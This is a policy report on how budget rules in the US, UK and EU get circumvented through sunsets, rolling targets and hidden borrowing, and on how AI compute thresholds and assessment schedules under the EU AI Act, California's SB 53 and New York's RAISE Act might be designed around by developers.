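In 2017 some Republicans proposed lengthening the budget window to 20 or 30 years. A longer window would have counted many of the costs that ten-year scores miss, but it would also have weakened the Byrd rule, which bars deficit increases only after the window ends. McClelland objected that forecasts so far ahead are too uncertain.

Suppose a tax cut costs $100 billion a year and has no offsets. With a ten-year window, it can pass under reconciliation if it expires after year ten, at a total cost of $1 trillion. With a thirty-year window, it can last thirty years and cost $3 trillion. The score would show the full $3 trillion, but a large score does not block a reconciliation bill that stays within its instructions. The majority that lengthened the window could also raise the limit in those instructions to $3 trillion.

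No law prevented Congress from using a longer window in 2017. VerBruggen points out that the Byrd rule specifies neither a baseline nor the length of the window, and the Budget Act only requires a budget resolution to cover at least five years. Congress nonetheless kept the ten-year window and set most of the individual tax cuts to expire. The baseline used in 2025 was more useful to the cuts' supporters than a thirty-year window would have been, because it let them make the cuts permanent.

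Congress could get the benefits of a longer horizon without weakening the Byrd rule by asking CBO for twenty-year or thirty-year estimates where feasible and still applying the rule from year eleven.

### Clearing the PAYGO scorecards

After the 2025 act became law, the Statutory PAYGO Act still required OMB to enter the new law's cost on its scorecards, and OMB does not use the Senate's new baseline for this. In an August 2025 letter to senior Democrats, the Congressional Budget Office put the average cost at $415 billion a year over five years and $339 billion a year over ten. The larger figure determines the automatic cuts, so OMB would have had to cut $415 billion from spending in fiscal 2026.

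OMB could not have cut that much. The law limits the reduction in Medicare to 4 percent, or about $45 billion, and exempts Social Security and many programs for people with low incomes. CBO estimated that only about $120 billion would be available from everything else. Cancelling all of it would have brought the total cuts to about $165 billion.

In November 2025, Congress set both scorecards to zero in the spending law that ended the government shutdown. Otherwise, OMB's tally for the year would have required cuts of $529 billion. That tally included other laws and covered a slightly different period.

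Automatic cuts under the 2010 act have never happened, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Budgetary Effects Excluded or Eliminated from the Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Scorecards* (2026). Between 2010 and 2025, Congress excluded or removed $12.07 trillion from the five-year scorecard and $17.07 trillion from the ten-year one.

| How Congress avoided the ten-year scorecard, 2010–2025 | $ trillion |
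|---|---|
| Exceptions in the 2010 act for existing policies and CLASS | 0.36 |
| Emergency designations | 2.04 |
| Exclusions written into later laws | 7.83 |
| Balances cleared from the scorecard | 6.85 |
| Total | 17.07 |

Not all of this was evasion. Most of the emergency amount dates from 2020, and paying for pandemic relief with immediate cuts elsewhere would have defeated much of its purpose. But emergencies account for only about an eighth of the total excluded. The largest exclusion was the $3.9 trillion cost of making most of the Bush tax cuts permanent. Congress also excluded the $1.5 trillion cost of the 2017 tax act, through a separate law that it passed shortly beforehand.

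Congress has sometimes cleared a scorecard to make the rules stricter. Keith reports that, under the PAYGO rules of the 1990s, it removed savings three times so that later laws could not spend them. One removal covered $505 billion over fiscal 1994 to 1998. Congress then began using appropriations acts near the end of the session to remove costs from the scorecard, which prevented automatic cuts of $10.5 billion for fiscal 2001 and $130.3 billion for fiscal 2002.

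The severity of the cuts may help explain why Congress keeps cancelling them. Both parties have a reason to agree on a reset when the cuts would wipe out whole programs, and lawmakers who expect a reset have little reason to worry about the scorecard when they vote for a tax cut.

### The 2026 budget resolution

Congress can also exempt a particular bill from a rule in advance. On April 23, 2026, the Senate voted 50 to 48 to adopt a budget resolution. The resolution allowed two committees in each chamber to increase deficits by up to $70 billion each through fiscal 2035, according to the Congressional Research Service's *S.Con.Res. 33* (2026). It also exempted the resulting reconciliation bill from the Senate's PAYGO rule, from a limit on short-term deficits and from the rule on deficits in later decades.

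The 2025 resolution contained the same exemptions, so the largest tax bill in years was exempt from the Senate's long-term rule, which would have been a serious obstacle to permanent tax cuts. The exemptions did not cover the Byrd rule, which is part of the Budget Act. Republicans got past that rule by using the new baseline.

The 2026 resolution also tightened some rules. It would permanently restore the 60-vote requirement for waiving several other budget rules, which had lapsed in September 2025. In June the Senate voted 53 to 46 to take up a reconciliation bill, according to Ballotpedia's *Senate moves reconciliation 2.0 to the floor for debate after stalled negotiations* (2026). The parliamentarian had already delayed the bill by finding that a provision on money for the White House ballroom broke the Byrd rule. The majority had exempted its own bill from three budget rules, but senators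 who wanted to amend it still needed 60 votes to waive the Budget Act. The day after the Senate voted to take up the bill, a motion to waive the Act for an amendment by Merkley failed with 52 votes in favor and 47 against (Senate Periodical Press Gallery, 2026).

VerBruggen proposes writing a current-law baseline and a ten-year maximum window into the Budget Act. He would also revive a rule against reconciliation bills that increase the deficit, which Congress set through budget resolutions from 2007 to 2015. A statute is harder to change than a budget resolution because the minority can usually filibuster its repeal. But PAYGO is also a statute, and Congress has passed 82 laws with exclusions from it, many with votes from both parties. Congress would also have to amend section 312, or a presiding officer could again rule that only the Budget chairman may decide whether a bill complies.

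## How rules and the length of the horizon change behaviour

Congress can waive, rewrite or cancel its budget rules, so they may have no effect. Any effect is hard to establish, because a Congress that adopts a strict rule probably wants smaller deficits already and might have cut them anyway. Auerbach (2009), in *US Experience with Federal Budget Rules*, gets around this problem by looking at the pattern of legislation as well as the size of the deficit. A Congress that simply wanted smaller deficits would have no particular reason to put its cuts in the one year that a rule counts.

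### Deficit cuts under one-year and five-year tests

CBO revises its budget projections about twice a year and separates changes caused by new laws from those caused by the economy or better data. For his 2008 study, Auerbach added up the legislative changes for each half-year from 1984 to 2007, which gave him 47 observations. He then compared three periods. From late 1985 to 1990, Gramm-Rudman-Hollings set one-year targets. The Budget Enforcement Act then applied a multi-year test, which Congress took seriously until about 1999. After that, Congress mostly set its rules aside.

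He also calculated when the deficit cuts in each period's laws would take effect, from the year of enactment to the fourth year after it. A permanent tax increase normally brings in a little more each year as the economy grows, so the cuts should rise gently. Under the Budget Enforcement Act they came later than that, with new laws increasing the deficit in the year Congress passed them and reducing it afterwards. Under Gramm-Rudman-Hollings, a much larger share of the savings came in the year of enactment, which was the only year that counted under its rules.

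Congress also cut deficits late just before Gramm-Rudman-Hollings, when it had no deficit limit to meet. This suggests that Congress tends to cut deficits late whatever the rules are, though there are only three observations from that period. The effect of the one-year test is therefore easier to see than the effect of the five-year test.

Many of the savings under the one-year test did not last. Robert Reischauer estimated in 1990 that half of the deficit reduction in the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings period came from one-time savings, including asset sales. If the government sells a loan for $100 million, it reduces this year's deficit by that amount but gives up the borrower's future repayments. The estimate covers only devices that an analyst can recognize, so it leaves out harder cases such as Roth accounts.

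The one-year targets may also have made recessions worse. Congress usually cuts taxes or spends more when the economy is weak, but Auerbach's estimates suggest that it did the opposite under Gramm-Rudman-Hollings. The targets made no allowance for recessions, so Congress could meet them only by raising taxes or cutting spending to offset the revenue lost to the weak economy.

That result fits the way the rule worked, but it rests on nine observations and is not statistically significant. Auerbach's estimate for non-defense appropriations in the same period uses only four annual figures. It shows Congress spending about 16 cents more for each dollar of improvement in the previous year's budget. The equation fits the data very closely, but an equation with three coefficients usually will when there are only four points.

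Other things changed at the same time as the rules. The Budget Enforcement Act was in force during most of Bill Clinton's presidency, and when Auerbach tried to separate the act's effect from that of having a Democratic president, he could detect neither. The economy was also growing for nearly all of that period. Auerbach suggests that the act may have lasted as long as it did because it required little that Congress would not have done anyway.

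### A horizon without a sharp edge

A one-year test encourages Congress to rush its savings, and a ten-year cap encourages sunsets, as in 2003. Auerbach (2004), in *Budget Windows, Sunsets, and Fiscal Control*, argues that both short and long windows fail. With a short window, legislators can push costs past the end. A long window includes years that today's laws hardly control, because later legislatures will rewrite those laws. It also gives legislators credit for shifting costs to the people the rules are supposed to protect.

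For example, under a thirty-year window Congress could spend $100 billion now and schedule a $100 billion tax increase for year 28, and the score would be zero. The tax would fall on people who are now children, unless a later Congress cancelled it.

Auerbach proposes a budget window that covers several years but gives less weight to the later ones. The proposal comes from a model in which rival parties run deficits while in power to commit money to their own priorities before the other side takes over. The right weights depend on how stable governments are and how hard it is to change existing policies. He argues that with a well-designed window, legislators would no longer gain by using sunsets to get around the limits, and a temporary provision could be assumed to be intended as temporary.

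Suppose, using invented weights, that a cost in year *t* counts at 0.9^*t* of its amount. A cost in year one then counts at 90 percent, one in year ten at about 35 percent, and one in year eleven at about 31 percent. The table shows how much a score improves when drafters postpone a cost of 1.

| Postponement | Ten-year window with a hard cut-off | Weights of 0.9^*t* |
|---|---|---|
| From year 10 to year 11 | 1 | 0.035 |
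| From year 1 to year 2 | 0 | 0.09 |
| From year 10 to year 30 | 1 | 0.31 |

Under gradual weights, moving a payment a short way across the edge of the window barely changes the score. Changing the date of the 2025 pension insurance premium improved the 2015 budget deal's score by $2.6 billion. With gradual weights, the same change would have improved it by about $90 million. But gradual weights also slightly reward delaying costs in all the other years, and a long delay still improves the score by a fair amount.

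The same weights could remove the incentive to use sunsets. Suppose a party has a fixed amount to spend on a tax cut and is considering dropping the cut in year ten to pay for a bigger one in year one. If all years count equally, each dollar it gives up in year ten buys a dollar in year one, which is a good trade because another Congress may repeal the year-ten cut anyway. With weights of 0.9^*t*, a dollar given up in year ten buys only about 39 cents in year one. If a law has a 90 percent chance of surviving each year, its chance of surviving from year one to year ten is also about 39 percent, so the party gains nothing from the swap.

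That result depends on the weights matching how long laws last. If a law had a 97 percent chance of surviving each year, a dollar of tax cuts in year ten would be worth as much to its sponsors as about 76 cents in year one, but would use only 39 cents of room under the cap, so they would gain by back-loading the tax cut. If they expected a later Congress to renew an expired cut, they would lose little by leaving year ten out, and the weights would have to fall faster to discourage a sunset.

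Somebody would have to choose the weights, and no single set would suit both a pension program that Congress is very reluctant to change and a tax credit that it rewrites every few years. Auerbach thinks that even a rough version would have helped. Congress would have received some credit for later savings under Gramm-Rudman-Hollings, and later years of tax cuts would have counted for less against the 2003 cap. He also considers putting a price on each dollar of deficit instead of setting an absolute limit, which would leave room for borrowing in a recession.

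### Fixed and rolling target dates

A fiscal rule can apply to a fixed calendar year or to a year that moves forward with each new forecast. The United Kingdom has relied heavily on the second kind, known as rolling targets. The chancellor of the exchequer (the finance minister) sets the fiscal rules, and the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), an independent official forecaster, judges whether the government is on course to meet them.

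According to the Institute for Government's *Fiscal rules in the UK since 1997*, the UK had a five-year rolling deficit target between 2022 and 2024. In 2023 a chancellor could meet such a target by promising spending cuts for 2028, and in 2024 by promising them for 2029. With a fixed target date, the year of the promised cuts would eventually arrive.

UK governments have rarely if ever carried out the tightening they promised under rolling targets, according to *From fiscal rules to fiscal traffic lights* (2026), by the Institute for Fiscal Studies (IFS), a research institute. On average, official forecasts made between June 2010 and March 2025 showed government debt rising for two years and then gradually falling, but it kept rising throughout the forecast period. The IFS attributes part of the difference to economic shocks and part to governments cancelling planned tax rises and spending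 cuts.

Fuel duty, the tax on petrol and diesel, has supplied many of those planned tax rises. The government's stated policy is to raise it in line with inflation. Parliament requires the OBR to base its forecasts on stated policy and not to consider alternatives, much as US law requires CBO to assume that tax cuts will expire on schedule. The OBR's *Fuel duty rates and policy risks to our forecast* (2016) lists nine announcements between 2011 and 2016 in which the government delayed or cancelled a rise. Each freeze appeared in the forecast as a cost, but the forecast still assumed increases in later years.

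In 2023 the IFS estimated that keeping the duty frozen would reduce revenue in 2027–28 by £6 billion compared with the official forecast. It argued that the government would do better to abandon the policy of raising the duty with inflation, which would lose the same revenue but make the forecast more believable. In November 2025 the chancellor, Rachel Reeves, extended the freeze to September 2026 and again planned increases after that. Business Motoring's *Autumn Budget 2025* (2025) quotes an OBR estimate of £120 billion for the total cost of the freezes from 2010–11 to 2026–27. In October 2026 her successor, John Healey, froze the duty for a fifteenth year in a row (Lyon, *Budget 2026*, 2026).

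Governments have also met their targets with tight spending plans for later years. The 2023 plans had day-to-day spending on public services growing by 1 percent a year after inflation in the years after 2025. According to the IFS, meeting commitments on health, childcare and defense and protecting schools would have left other departments facing cuts of 1.5 percent a year. The Institute for Government's *Strengthening UK fiscal framework* (2024) calls plans like these "fiscal fiction". Richard Hughes, then head of the OBR, described the fiscal framework as "increasingly gamed", according to the New Economics Foundation's *Playing by the fiscal rules* (2023).

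A new government took office in 2024 and did much the same. Reeves's first budget raised spending quickly at first and then by only 1.3 percent a year. City AM's *Reeves playing 'same silly games' as her predecessors, IFS says* quotes Paul Johnson, then director of the IFS, as saying she was meeting her borrowing target by "repeating the same silly manoeuvres".

### The UK's 2024 rule change

Reeves also changed the rules in that budget. The Institute for Government's *Current UK fiscal rules* explains that revenue now has to cover day-to-day spending by 2029–30. That date was fixed until 2026, when it became the third year of the forecast and the target began to roll forward, staying three years ahead.

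She also adopted a different measure of debt, which subtracts assets such as student loans and so gave her more room under her own rule to borrow for investment. But there was a respectable case for reform. The previous limit covered all borrowing, and the Institute for Government welcomed the new focus on day-to-day spending because it gave ministers less reason to cut investment.

The shorter horizon should make empty promises harder, because the government now sets departmental budgets for at least three years at a time. The IFS therefore expects spending plans for the target year to be realistic more often. The early evidence is mixed. The OBR (2026) reports that decisions in the October 2026 budget increased borrowing in the near term and reduced it in the medium term, the familiar pattern. But this was only one budget, and the later savings may still happen.

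Rolling targets can avoid sharp changes in policy after a small change in the forecast or an economic shock, which is how Reeves defended hers. The Gramm-Rudman-Hollings targets lacked that flexibility, and Congress relaxed them once and then gave them up when a recession began in 1990. The UK has also changed its fiscal rules often. By March 2024 it was on its ninth set since 1997, according to the Institute for Government.

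### Hidden borrowing under the EU's deficit limit

Countries that use the euro are supposed to keep their annual deficits below 3 percent of GDP and their debt below 60 percent. Von Hagen and Wolff (2006), in *What do deficits tell us about debt?*, note that breaking the deficit limit did more harm to a government's reputation than breaking the debt limit. A government therefore had a reason to borrow in ways that added to its debt but not to its official deficit.

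A government can use a state-owned company to keep spending out of its reported deficit. Suppose it borrows €1 billion to cover the losses of its national railway. It should record the money as spending, which increases the deficit. If it says instead that it is buying shares in the railway and expects a market return, the deficit stays the same, though the debt rises by €1 billion.

Von Hagen and Wolff looked for such borrowing by subtracting each year's deficit from the increase in debt. If a country reports a deficit of €28 billion and its debt rises by €40 billion, the remaining €12 billion is called a stock-flow adjustment. Ordinary accounting differences also produce these adjustments, but those should mostly cancel out over time. The adjustments averaged 1.56 percent of GDP a year from 1981 to 2003 in the 15 countries that then made up the EU. By 2003, Greece's debt exceeded the amount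 implied by its past deficits by 43 percent of GDP, and Germany's did by 15 percent of GDP.

These totals exaggerate the gaming. Finland had the largest gap, at 64 percent of GDP, but it had been running budget surpluses and using them to buy assets. Over 6 percentage points of Germany's gap came from 1995, when the federal government took over the debts of the agency that had managed East German state companies. Even the United States, which was not subject to the EU's limits, had a gap of 9 percent of GDP.

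The change over time is more convincing. After the EU's rules took effect, larger stock-flow adjustments became systematically associated with lower reported deficits. The relationship was strongest when a government would otherwise have exceeded the limit. It was also stronger for the part of the deficit that a recession causes, which is the most painful part to eliminate. Ordinary accounting differences would probably not follow the deficit limit in this way.

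The limit may also have affected the official deficits, though not always by reducing them. The IFS cites research by Caselli and colleagues (2018) which found that EU countries moved toward the 3 percent limit from both sides, with fewer running very large deficits or large surpluses.

### Did the rules reduce deficits?

The evidence that rules reduce overall deficits is weaker than the evidence that they change the timing and form of policy. In Auerbach's data, new laws reduced deficits under Gramm-Rudman-Hollings, changed them little under the Budget Enforcement Act, and increased them once Congress had stopped following the rules. The table combines his separate averages for revenue and spending. The right-hand column shows estimates of what Congress would have done if the budget and the economy had been in the same state in every period.

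| Period | Average change in the deficit from new laws, % of GDP per half-year | Adjusted for the budget and the economy |
|---|---|---|
| Gramm-Rudman-Hollings, 1986–1990 | −0.14 | −0.06 |
| Budget Enforcement Act, 1991–1999 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| After the act's decline, 1999–2007 | +0.33 | +0.07 |

The adjustment leaves the periods in the same order, which is consistent with the rules having had some effect. But it shrinks the difference between the first and last periods by more than two-thirds, from 0.46 to 0.13 percentage points. The remaining difference could be due to the rules or to the politics of the time.

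Auerbach and Yagan (2024), in *Robust Fiscal Stabilization*, extend the data and find that Congress stopped responding to rising deficit projections. From 1984 to 2003, when CBO's projected deficit rose by 1 percent of GDP, Congress on average passed laws within the next half-year that cut deficits by 0.15 percent of GDP. In today's economy, that would be about $45 billion in cuts after a $300 billion increase. From 2004 to 2024, the response was indistinguishable from zero. They exclude the second half of 2020 because pandemic relief was unusually large, but including it would make the contrast between the two periods stronger.

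The Budget Enforcement Act expired in 2002 and Congress's response to projected deficits vanished soon afterwards, which offers some support for the idea that rules mattered. But Auerbach's earlier study found that Congress reacted to projected deficits at least as strongly from 1999 to 2007, when it was largely ignoring the act, as it had while following the act. The response also did not return after both chambers adopted new PAYGO rules in 2007 and Congress passed the PAYGO statute in 2010. It seems more likely that Congress stopped caring as much about deficits and then stopped enforcing its rules.

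Better evidence that rules can affect totals comes from US states, most of which have to balance their budgets every year. According to von Hagen and Wolff's review of earlier research, James Poterba (1994) found that states with stricter rules closed unexpected deficits faster. The review also cites Henning Bohn and Robert Inman (1996), who studied 47 states and found that a balanced-budget requirement significantly improved a state's finances only if it was in the state constitution and an independently elected supreme court enforced it. Congress, by contrast, can waive its own rules, and a UK chancellor can propose new ones.

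Strict state rules have also led to workarounds. Von Hagen (1991) found that states with debt limits borrowed more in forms the limits did not cover. Kiewiet and Szakaly (1996) found that when states restricted their own borrowing, local governments borrowed more.

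## Compute thresholds in AI law and how they can be designed around

Compute thresholds trigger legal duties once training uses more than a set amount of computation. Like state debt limits, they leave room for workarounds, because developers can make models more capable in ways that the laws count only partly or not at all.

### The thresholds in 2026

The European Union has the lowest threshold for its strictest duties. *Article 51* of the EU's AI Act (European Commission) presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total. The provider must then evaluate the model, reduce any "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from cyberattack. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission's enforcement powers began on August 2, 2026. The Commission can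 fine a provider up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Passing the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP creates only a presumption, which a provider can contest by arguing that its model does not match the most advanced models. The provider's duties continue while the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models.

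A separate test covers companies that modify someone else's model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat such a company as the provider of a new model if its changes use more than a third as much computation as training the original did. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the threshold was set high so that most modifications don't create new duties.

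California's SB 53 applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have additional obligations (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). The revenue test includes affiliates, so a large company can't avoid these obligations by moving its AI laboratory into a subsidiary with no sales.

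New York's RAISE Act originally defined a large developer by its spending on compute, with thresholds of $5 million for a single model and $100 million in total. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), an amendment replaced these thresholds with California's revenue test. A start-up that had spent $300 million on training and had almost no revenue would have been a large developer under the first version but not the second.

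| Rule | Compute test | Further test | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | Commission can designate models below this | In force, with fines since August |
| EU guidelines on modified models | More than a third of the original model's compute | Only for companies other than the original provider | Non-binding guidance |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations | Revenue above $500 million for the strictest duties | In force |
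| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | More than 10²⁶ operations | Revenue above $500 million for the strictest duties | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |

As DLA Piper (2025) notes, the same 10²⁶ figure appeared in President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which is no longer in force. The EU amended its AI Act in 2026, partly because technical standards were late, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). Article 51, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, still has the 10²⁵ threshold.

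### Why legislators chose compute

Developers can estimate training compute while they are still planning a model, before there is anything to test. For many language models, a simple formula gives a good approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the words or pieces of words it learns from. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³, or 9 × 10²⁴, FLOP.

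An inspector can check a company's reported training compute against the hardware it used. Suppose a company reports using 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train a model on Nvidia's H100, a widely used chip that can perform up to 989 trillion operations a second. If the chips ran at half that speed on average, the training should have taken about 5 million chip-hours. If the company had rented 15 million chip-hours, it would need to explain the difference.

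*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research service, lists other advantages. Outsiders can verify a model's training compute without learning much about how the model works, and because computation is expensive, the duties fall mainly on companies that can afford them. The study also reproduces data from Epoch AI, a research group, on 231 language models. Those trained with more compute were better at predicting the next token.

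Cohere, a company that develops AI models, criticizes compute thresholds in *The Limits of Thresholds* but acknowledges that outsiders can verify compute and that developers can often measure it early. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* presents a threshold as a way to identify models that deserve closer scrutiny. If a harmless model exceeds the threshold, it undergoes some unnecessary testing. A dangerous model that stays below the threshold is a more serious problem, because its developer may have no legal duty to look for the danger.

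### How training compute can miss capability

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation, even when no one is trying to avoid a law. A model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP today should therefore be more capable than one trained with the same amount a few years ago.

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples, often to improve a particular skill. Erben and colleagues explain that it can greatly improve specific abilities with relatively little computation, and that total compute is a poor guide to how well a model does any single task. The EU counts a provider's own fine-tuning toward a model's total compute, but it gives an operation spent practicing cyberattacks the same weight as one spent reading old web pages.

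Distillation trains a smaller "student" model to imitate a larger "parent". Suppose a developer trains a parent with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, uses 10²⁴ to generate private training examples with it, and uses 3 × 10²⁴ to train the student. Under the annex to the Commission's guidelines, the student's total includes generating the examples and training the student, but not training the parent. The total is therefore 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well below the threshold, although much of the student's ability comes from a parent far above the threshold.

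The developer might not escape the rules this way, because the guidelines also treat everything a provider develops from one large initial training run as a single model, and they mention distillation among the techniques that make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins. The Commission could therefore argue that parent and student are the same model, though this would be harder if an unrelated company trained the student. The developer would have separate legal duties for the parent if it sold the parent in the EU, and perhaps also if it only used the parent internally, since the guidelines count some internal uses as putting a model on the market.

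New York's original text covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million in computation, according to JD Supra, a legal publisher. The amended act defines a frontier model only by the 10²⁶ test, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

Reusing an earlier model also saves computation, but the EU's accounting is stricter here. A developer that merges two models or starts from the parameters of an old one has to include the computation that went into them. It can leave out failed experiments that only taught its researchers something, and the computation used to generate artificial training data that is publicly accessible. In principle, a developer could publish its artificial data to avoid counting that computation, but its competitors would then get the data for free.

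The training total excludes computation done when a model is used, because under the European Commission's *Recital 111* it covers only work done before deployment. Models such as OpenAI's o1 work through a problem at length before they answer, and a user can also have a model try a problem 100 times and keep the best attempt. That takes about 100 times as much computation as a single try and may solve problems that one try would not.

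### One model, two modifications

Suppose a company trains the 100-billion-parameter model described above, using 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The model is then modified twice, each time with 30 percent of the original compute, or 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

| Stage | Compute added, FLOP | Running total, FLOP | Above 10²⁵? | Added compute as a share of the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original training | 9 × 10²⁴ | 9 × 10²⁴ | No | |
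| First modification | 2.7 × 10²⁴ | 1.17 × 10²⁵ | Yes | 30% |
| Second modification | 2.7 × 10²⁴ | 1.44 × 10²⁵ | Yes | 30% |

If the original company makes both changes, splitting the work doesn't help. The Commission adds up all the compute a provider uses on a model, before and after release, so the total passes 10²⁵ at the first modification. The one-third test doesn't apply here because it covers only other companies, as Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) confirms. Hiring a contractor doesn't help either, since the Commission also counts work done on the provider's behalf. And if the company planned the modifications from the start, it should have included them in the estimate the Commission expects before the main training run.

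The result changes if two unrelated companies make one modification each. Each stays below the one-third threshold, so neither company normally becomes the provider of a new model. The original company is responsible only for a model of 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The final model was trained with 1.44 × 10²⁵ FLOP in total, but nobody may have the duties that usually come with that much compute unless the Commission designates the model.

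If a single outside company makes both changes, its modifications add up to 60 percent of the original compute, but it is unclear from the guidelines whether successive changes should be added together. If the Commission did add them, the company would become a provider. Its model would probably also count as passing 10²⁵, because the annex includes the computation used to produce any parameters a developer reuses.

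The guidelines make an exception when an outside company neither knows nor can estimate how much computation the original model took. If that model is not classed as a systemic risk, a fixed threshold of a third of 10²³ FLOP replaces the one-third test. Each modification in the example is about 80 times larger than that, so a company that knew nothing about the original would become a provider, while a better-informed company making the same change would not.

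*A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025) proposes looking at how much a model's behavior has changed instead. This would cover both a small modification with a large effect and a series of modifications. It would be harder to apply than a count of operations, because someone would have to choose which behaviors to test and how much change makes a model new.

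The Commission's allowance for measurement error adds some uncertainty. A provider's estimate has to be accurate, in its best judgment, to within 30 percent, so a reported 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP is consistent with a true figure of up to 1.17 × 10²⁵. The allowance exists because compute is hard to estimate before training is finished, and a provider that knowingly chose the low end would not be using its best judgment. But a regulator would find it hard to prove bad faith over a gap of that size.

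The two US laws would not apply to this example, since 1.44 × 10²⁵ is far below their threshold of 10²⁶. If every figure were ten times larger, a company that did all the work itself would pass that threshold at the first modification, because both laws also count the compute used for later fine-tuning.

### Has any developer done this?

Erben and colleagues warn that every legal definition of compute gives developers a reason to favor designs that "comply technically while circumventing the spirit" of the rule. Their executive summary gives no example of a developer that has done so. The distillation and modification examples above, which show what the EU's wording may allow, are also hypothetical.

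Researchers could look for avoidance by plotting the training compute of many models and checking whether an unusual number fall just below a threshold. Epoch AI's estimates are the obvious data to use, but Erben and colleagues found that, among the companies making the new reasoning models, only DeepSeek had shared detailed information about its training methods or how it divided its compute. Estimates for the others depend on indirect evidence, and an error of 50 percent is enough to move a model across the threshold. Legal disputes could reveal more, but the Commission has had the power to fine providers only since August 2026.

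Even a clear cluster of models below 10²⁵ FLOP could simply reflect the lower cost of smaller training runs. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, with the chips again running at half speed, 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $11 million, and half the computation costs half as much. Smaller models are also cheaper to run, which matters more to a company that answers millions of questions a day. Such a company would have good reason to distill a large model into a small one even if the AI Act did not exist.

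The incentive to avoid the law also varies a lot between companies. A leading laboratory with several models above 10²⁶ FLOP already needs staff and procedures to comply, so keeping one more model below the threshold saves it little. A smaller company whose best model would barely pass 10²⁵ has more to gain from staying below that threshold, because it could avoid the strictest duties altogether.

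Better evidence of deliberate avoidance would come from how a company chose the size of a training run. It would be suspicious, for example, if a company cut a planned run from 1.2 × 10²⁵ to 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP after talking to its lawyers, even though it had already paid for the chips and the model was still improving. Also, if the EU raised its threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP and a cluster of models moved up with it, cost would be a poor explanation, because the price of computation would not have changed. Until someone finds such evidence, deliberate avoidance is only a possibility under the rules.

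### Who can change the thresholds

There is more evidence of efforts to change the thresholds themselves. Bertuzzi (2025) reports that France and Germany pushed for a higher EU threshold to ease the burden on local companies. To address opponents' concerns, legislators raised SB 53's revenue test from $100 million to $500 million and dropped a requirement for independent audits, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis.

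A higher threshold can also be good policy. Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP because the current one would include older models that probably pose no systemic risk, and regulators can properly examine only a limited number of models. They suggest concentrating on the 10 to 20 most advanced. Training compute for notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. At that rate, a threshold set at the frontier falls a factor of ten behind within about a year and a half.

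But improvements in efficiency are a reason to lower the threshold, because building a model that can, for example, help with a serious cyberattack takes less computation each year. A regulator that wants to examine every model this capable should probably lower the threshold, while one that wants early warning from the newest models should raise it as those models grow. The AI Act is closer to the second approach, since it defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models.

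The Commission can change the 10²⁵ figure through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation, without reopening the whole law, but it has been slow to do so. In July 2025 it planned to brief member states on an update that September, and a review of the threshold was among its priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). But in April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission had still not committed to a change, although tens of models were expected to pass the threshold within months.

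California has less flexibility. Its Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions, but only the legislature can change them. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the attorney general adjust the definitions by regulation, but legislators removed that power.

Erben and colleagues suggest that the EU review its threshold twice a year or tie it to the largest known training run, perhaps at a tenth of that run's compute. If the largest run used 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, the threshold would be 2 × 10²⁶. A moving threshold would be harder to design around, because a competitor's next model could change it while a developer's own was still in training. But developers would also find it harder to know which duties to prepare for, and one very large run could exempt many smaller models from scrutiny that had become no safer.

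## AI assessments tied to release dates and review intervals

A compute threshold determines which models a rule covers. The rules also set when a developer must assess or report on those models, often based on a release date or the date of the last report. Just as a ten-year budget score leaves out costs in year eleven, an assessment made for a release can leave out how staff use the model beforehand and how customers use it afterwards.

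### What starts the clock

A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the US government early access to the most capable models. California's SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice set reporting duties, and developers can sign the Code to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* publicly summarizes how the company meets the Code. The companies' own safety frameworks add further triggers for assessments. The table uses the July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025.

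| Regime | When a developer has to act |
|---|---|
| US voluntary framework | Gives the government access up to 30 days before release |
| SB 53 | Publishes a report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. Large developers also send the state a summary of risks from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they specify |
| EU Code of Practice | Sends regulators a report before putting a model on the market, updates it when its reasoning no longer holds, and updates it at least every six months for its most capable models, with some exceptions |
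| Anthropic | Publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, plus a separate analysis when a model is significantly more capable or risky than those it has already analyzed |
| OpenAI | Assesses a new or updated deployment that might plausibly reach a capability threshold |
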